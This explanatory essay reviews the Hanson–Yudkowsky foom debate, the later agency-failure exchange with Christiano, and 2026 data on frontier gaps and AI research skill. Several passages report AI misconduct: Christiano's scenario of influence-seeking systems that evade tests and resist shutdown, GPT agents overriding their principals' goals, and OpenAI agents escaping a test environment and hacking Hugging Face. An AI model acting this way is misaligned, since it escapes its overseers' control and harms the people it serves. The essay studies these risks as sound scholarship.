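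The other objection was that progress may look ordinary until it crosses a threshold. One reader gave the example of the first atomic bomb, where many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson replied that anyone who cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence was claiming that AI had already crossed some threshold. His reply answers the argument from AlphaGo Zero, but it doesn't rule out AI crossing a threshold later.

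A normal result would also offer only limited reassurance, because ordinary research is already quite lumpy. If citations follow a lognormal distribution whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top tenth of papers gets about 43% of the citations and the top hundredth about 11%. Hanson never said exactly how lumpy progress would have to be for one team to foom.

### How quickly rivals catch up

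A more direct way to look for single-team jumps is to measure how long others take to match the leader. In October 2026 the leading companies were very close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The gap between the older models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 8 points. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as higher than an earlier trend predicted. This five-point lead is noticeable, but it is far from one team outgrowing everyone else.

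Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how far the rest of the world is behind the leading developers. For each major open release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had scored above three closed flagship models on another index, with only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it.

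Other measures put open models further behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model in October matched the closed models of six to seven months before. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

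The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so public scores may make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

These gaps are relevant to foom because they measure how far one developer can get ahead of the others. At the present pace of progress they are evidence against it, but the same lag would matter far more if progress were faster. If capability doubled every week, a 93-day lead would make the leader about 10,000 times as capable as the follower.

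The leading companies also differ from the small team in Hanson's definition because they depend on huge amounts of hardware. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States, compared with about 10% in China. Hardware could let a few rich companies get far ahead of everyone else without any secret insight. That would concentrate power, but it wouldn't be a tiny project overtaking the world in weeks.

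Sudden gains still happen on particular tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a well-defended computer network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. A pass-or-fail test like this can hide a lot of partial progress, as the yield of the first atomic bomb did. AISI had not yet tested other companies' leading models, so the result doesn't show that only OpenAI's models could carry out the attack. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the same score.

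All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article in Axios, cites more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more capable than the public ones. This weakens the evidence from public scores, because the leaders may be further ahead than outsiders can measure. But the article describes such models at two rival companies, and it would support foom more strongly if one were far ahead of the other.

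### AI that chooses experiments

Yudkowsky's original argument depended on AI that improves AI, and researchers have begun to measure part of this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate agent wrote the code, so that skill at choosing experiments could be measured separately from skill at coding. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

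Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

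The newest models reach a good result much sooner than earlier ones, but the quality of the final results rose much more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no acceleration. Faster experiments also speed up only part of a project. If experiments take 60% of its time, doing them 2.3 times as fast makes the whole project about 1.5 times as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Models do worse when they have to judge what is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the research available in 2025 and compared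 them with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. In Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work, Mantell and Stewart also reported that the models struggled to design informative experiments for open-ended tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into an existing forecast, assuming the recent trend continues. The chance that choosing experiments better would by itself lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This is evidence about speed more than about foom, since Anthropic sells access to Claude Opus 5.5 and other teams can use it for research too.

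The same skill would be relevant to foom if a company had a much better research model, kept it private and used it to build the next one. The company's lead could then grow with each generation, and outsiders comparing public models would not see this until it released one of the private models.

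## If no single system takes over suddenly, is early work on AI risk still justified?

In August 2017 Hanson argued that the case for society to work on AI risk now, rather than later, depends mostly on foom. He first compared AI systems with organizations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world. Small organizations survive alongside large ones. Owners have good reason to control a firm, since they may otherwise lose their investment and have to pay for the damage. Outsiders hardly need to know how the firm works inside.

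Hanson credited law, competition, social norms and politics with restraining organizations. If a firm harms people, its victims can sue, its customers can leave, others can shun it and governments can act against it. Nobody has to approve the firm's actions in advance or understand its motives in detail. Hanson saw no reason why these methods would stop working on organizations that use advanced AI, unless one system became more powerful than everyone who might restrain it.

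Hanson admitted that the usual methods sometimes fail, as wars, revolutions and thefts show. These methods also don't let any generation keep control of the world, though they do let older people save for a comfortable retirement. Some people want today's humans to keep control over all later generations, including machines. Hanson thought this would be very hard and perhaps not worth doing. But he counted that goal, along with foom, as one of the two main reasons to make AI risk a priority for society now.

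One weakness of the comparison is that organizations consist of people. Soldiers can refuse orders and employees can report fraud, so anyone who wants to turn an army or a firm against the public has to win over many of its members. Someone who uses AI to run the army or firm has to win over far fewer people.

### Reasons for urgency without foom

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, drafted a reply that month and posted it in 2019. Dai doubted that property rights would survive once AIs were far more capable than people, even if many AIs advanced together. An AI that reliably shares human values could also cost more to design and run, so careful developers might never catch up if careless ones came first. Even if AIs respected human property, their share of the economy would keep growing, perhaps slowly by their standards but quickly by human ones. Superintelligent AIs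 might also arrive soon after human-level ones and use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people want. Dai didn't know how anyone could protect their mind from this without an equally capable AI helping them.

Hanson and Dai disagreed partly about what would count as a disaster. In his 2009 post on law and values, Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly want the locals to obey the law and respect their property. Hanson thought humans could live well on such terms in a very rich world. Dai thought it would be a great loss if human values shaped only a tiny share of the universe, even if humans lived comfortably.

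They also disagreed about timing. Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, not on how early they start. He argued that because savings grow and knowledge improves, it makes sense to wait for a warning if there will be one. One reader objected that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Dai added that the field lacked talent more than money, and that a researcher who stays out of it today doesn't create extra researchers later. Hanson's argument works well for money but less well for skill, which people often gain by working on a problem.

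### Christiano's two-part scenario

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described another route to disaster in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019). In the first part of his scenario, he expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A machine can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check the result, but it can't learn that way how to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police would reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. People would slowly lose influence over where society was going, perhaps without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

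In the second part, some AI systems start to seek influence. Many goals could lead a system to do this, and such a system would try to pass any test meant to catch it. These systems could become entrenched and then turn on people quite suddenly. An automated company might take the money and run, or an automated police force might seize resources and resist shutdown. If enough systems failed together, people would be unable to recover.

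In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson replied that economists had studied this kind of problem for decades. A principal pays an agent to do something, but the agent may know things the principal doesn't and may want something else. The agent can then earn an "agency rent", a gain beyond the cost of its service, and the principal may suffer an "agency failure" by getting less of what they want.

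Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose the work is worth 100 and the principal loses 10 of it, which leaves 90. If better agents raise the value to 200 and the losses rise to 20, the principal keeps 180 and is much better off. More capable agents leave the principal worse off only if

increase in losses > increase in value

In this example, the losses would have to exceed 110 out of 200. If they reached 150, the principal would keep only 50. Hanson took Christiano to mean that losses would outgrow value by enough to cause a catastrophe, and he knew of nothing in the research that supported this.

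The research does find that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when few others could do the job, or when agents can easily coordinate with one another. But Hanson said it had not found smarter agents to be worse, all else equal. Most models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run the kingdom. He saw no obvious reason why the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and suspected the opposite. He argued that anyone who thought AI was radically different should have to show why.

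Some items on Hanson's list imply lower rents for AI, and others imply higher ones. Any one copy of a model should earn lower rents because a company can easily replace it with another copy. But copies of the same model might also coordinate unusually easily, which should raise their rents.

### Do the economists' models apply?

Christiano answered in the comments that the principal in the models is usually perfectly rational too. He argued that if the principal can't follow the agent's reasoning, the effect should be much the same as if the agent had private information, which economists treat as a cause of losses. Hanson replied that only some kinds of private information cause losses, such as information about an agent's ability and effort. He added that some models do combine perfectly rational agents with less rational principals, and that the extra rents in those models aren't huge.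 He asked for a concrete model in which greater intelligence causes the losses.

Rohin Shah, who had also doubted Drexler's picture of many AI services, raised a more basic objection. A rational principal can always decline to hire an agent, so in the standard models the principal never ends up worse off than with no agent. This weakens Hanson's evidence a good deal, because the models rule out by assumption the kind of outcome Christiano feared.

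Christiano also changed the story of the child monarch so that the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to rely increasingly on advisers and gives up influence as the rivalry becomes too complicated to follow. Hanson wanted a model of this as well, since he doubted that two competitors would both lose when the pool of available agents improved.

Christiano denied that he was predicting unusually large agency losses. He was mainly worried that people would lose influence over the future, even if they became richer. Hanson said in AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that this reply baffled him because he had thought agency failure was the whole point of the post.

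Ordinary rents could lead to the outcome Christiano described, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AIs have used their rents to acquire 10% of the world's wealth and people own the rest. If human wealth then grows by 2% a year and AI wealth by 5%, the AIs own more than half after about 76 years. By then people are about four and a half times as rich as they were at the start. Hanson could reasonably call this a comfortable retirement, even though Christiano would call it a permanent loss of control.

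Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered the child monarch example with real cases. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study places where strong institutions punish betrayal, and that nobody could count on institutions to restrain powerful AIs.

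These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because advisers have deposed many adult rulers too. One reader pointed out that the useful comparison is whether child rulers fall more often than adult ones, but nobody in the discussion supplied those figures. Hanson similarly argued that a few examples of betrayal don't show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. But the severity of rare betrayals also matters, because smarter agents could serve most people better and still make those betrayals far more destructive.

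In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the economists' models are much use for understanding AI. They searched the literature and talked to several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that the models' results depend heavily on detailed assumptions, so a result about one kind of job may not apply to another. Most of the models assume that courts enforce contracts, which Carlier and Davidson thought was reasonable while AIs were about as clever as people, or if other powerful AIs did the enforcing.

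They also explained why Christiano's scenario needn't conflict with the economics. An agency model may show how much an agent earns, but not what it does with the money. If an employee saves up, buys a gun and shoots the employer, no measure of agency rents includes the employer's loss.

A sudden accident raises a different problem. Carlier and Davidson took an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI to fix the rising acidity of the oceans. The AI invents a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they leave out the cause of this disaster, which is that people did not foresee what the AI would do.

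Hanson objected that he had never called the research strong evidence against Christiano, only a reason to put the burden of proof on those who thought AI was different. He also complained that people can dismiss any theory by pointing out that its assumptions may be false. He said human principals overlook things all the time, so economists would have good reason to model this if it mattered a great deal. Carlier and Davidson answered that a sudden, massive gap in intelligence would make people overlook far more than usual.

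Hanson was right that nobody had produced a model in which smarter agents cause catastrophe. But economists had hardly studied the situation in dispute, so the lack of a model is weak evidence about it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, made a better point in Hanson's favor, which is that people have pursued measurable targets ever harder since the industrial revolution, and life has generally kept improving.

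### AI agents as agents

People can now test some of this on real AI systems. Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and reported in 2023 that both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior more when the amount of hidden information changed, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. The results show that AI agents can put other aims ahead of their principals' wishes, but not that smarter agents do so more.

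The usual remedies may also work less well on software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An employer can offer a human agent a bonus, check their work, and sue or fire them for cheating. Kolt argues that financial rewards might not change how an AI pursues its goal, that people may struggle to monitor an agent that works very fast or in surprising ways, and that it is unclear how anyone would fine or shame it. Kolt therefore wants clear rules on which developers, operators and users must pay for harm. Hanson also relied on liability, but he expected existing arrangements to be more or less enough.

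*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* connects Christiano's scenario with a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. As firms and governments replace people with AI, they have less need to keep people satisfied. Losses in one area can then make it harder to resist in another, because economic power affects politics and culture. This bears directly on Hanson's comparison with organizations, since law, competition, norms and politics restrain the powerful partly because the powerful need workers, customers, soldiers and voters.

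### The case for waiting

Hanson thought it was too early to solve agency problems with AI, even if they proved severe. He asked AI Impacts to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little about either to do anything useful. Engineers anticipate failures that have never happened, but they usually start from a particular design. They can ask what happens in a nuclear plant if a certain pipe bursts because the plan shows where the pipe is. Most technologies also fail on a small scale first, as cars do, which gives people a chance to learn.

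Hanson thought some people should keep working on AI risk, because somebody always has to check whether the time has come, but that ten to a hundred people might be enough. He was more bothered that AI risk took up so much of the attention of people willing to think seriously about the future. He also feared that repeated false alarms would lead the public to ignore a real one.

The case for waiting also depends on how lumpy progress is. If human-level AI will arrive all at once, at an unpredictable moment, after an average wait of 200 years, the chance is about 0.5% each year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify preparing. If AI instead improves through many small steps, and after several decades people can tell that they are only halfway there, the chance that it arrives in the next five years is much lower. So Hanson's argument works only if progress is gradual and people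 know roughly how far they still have to go.

In 2022 Hanson predicted that if AI resembled earlier technologies, many suppliers would sell similar systems at similar prices, and the systems' abilities would grow no faster than customers could put them to use. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army could do more damage by refusing to obey its owners. Hanson compared this to a coup, a danger that owners and governments already know how to guard against. If an AI injured bystanders, for instance by crashing a car, he thought liability insurance would cover the losses.

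Human coups usually happen one at a time, but if thousands of firms rely on copies of the same model, one fault could affect all of them at once. This is the correlated failure that Christiano feared, and insurance wouldn't help much if it ruined the insurers too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Other economists are less willing to wait. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) warns that people might discover AI's dangers too late to avert them. Myerson is especially concerned that AI could concentrate power and undermine political institutions, including some that Hanson relied on.

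Hanson wrote in 2022 that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) cites OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was nothing like a coup, and it fits Hanson's expectation that problems would appear on a small scale first. But he also said that people should work on concrete problems once they appear, and by that standard at least some work on controlling AI is no longer early.

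### A century or a decade?

Hanson's argument for waiting relied heavily on a long timeline. In 2012 he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, and he still thought so in 2019. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. If it had come a tenth of the way, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. He trusted this method more than direct forecasts, which often put human-level AI about 40 or 50 years away, because people gave much later dates when asked when most workers would lose their jobs. The method greatly overestimates the remaining time if progress speeds up, and Hanson accepted that past experience would be a poor guide if conditions changed.

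Hanson also studied ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were. The features that predicted automation had hardly changed in twenty years, and jobs that became more automated showed almost no change in wages or employment. But these data record what employers have already adopted, so they may give little warning of a sudden improvement in what AI can do.

In the 2019 discussion with Dai, Hanson said he would happily bet against Christiano's estimates of about a 15% chance that human labor would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty, which he called "crazy extreme". Human labor is not obsolete in late 2026, so Hanson has not lost that argument yet. His confidence that AI was nowhere near human level now looks much less justified. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional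 questions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and fast-growing AI revenue, but also AI's continuing trouble running a business.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for a wide range of dates and thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away. That would be around 2036, only 17 years after the interview in which Hanson expected it to take a century or more. Ord's date may prove too early, since 80,000 Hours gives four reasons long timelines are still possible. But it is now very hard to be confident that transformative AI is far enough away to put off work on its risks.

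Hanson has remained just as doubtful about foom since 2022. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may bring sooner. He sees AIs as humanity's descendants and expects them to change their values and win conflicts with their ancestors, as descendants usually have. He also thinks people should insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs to AI.
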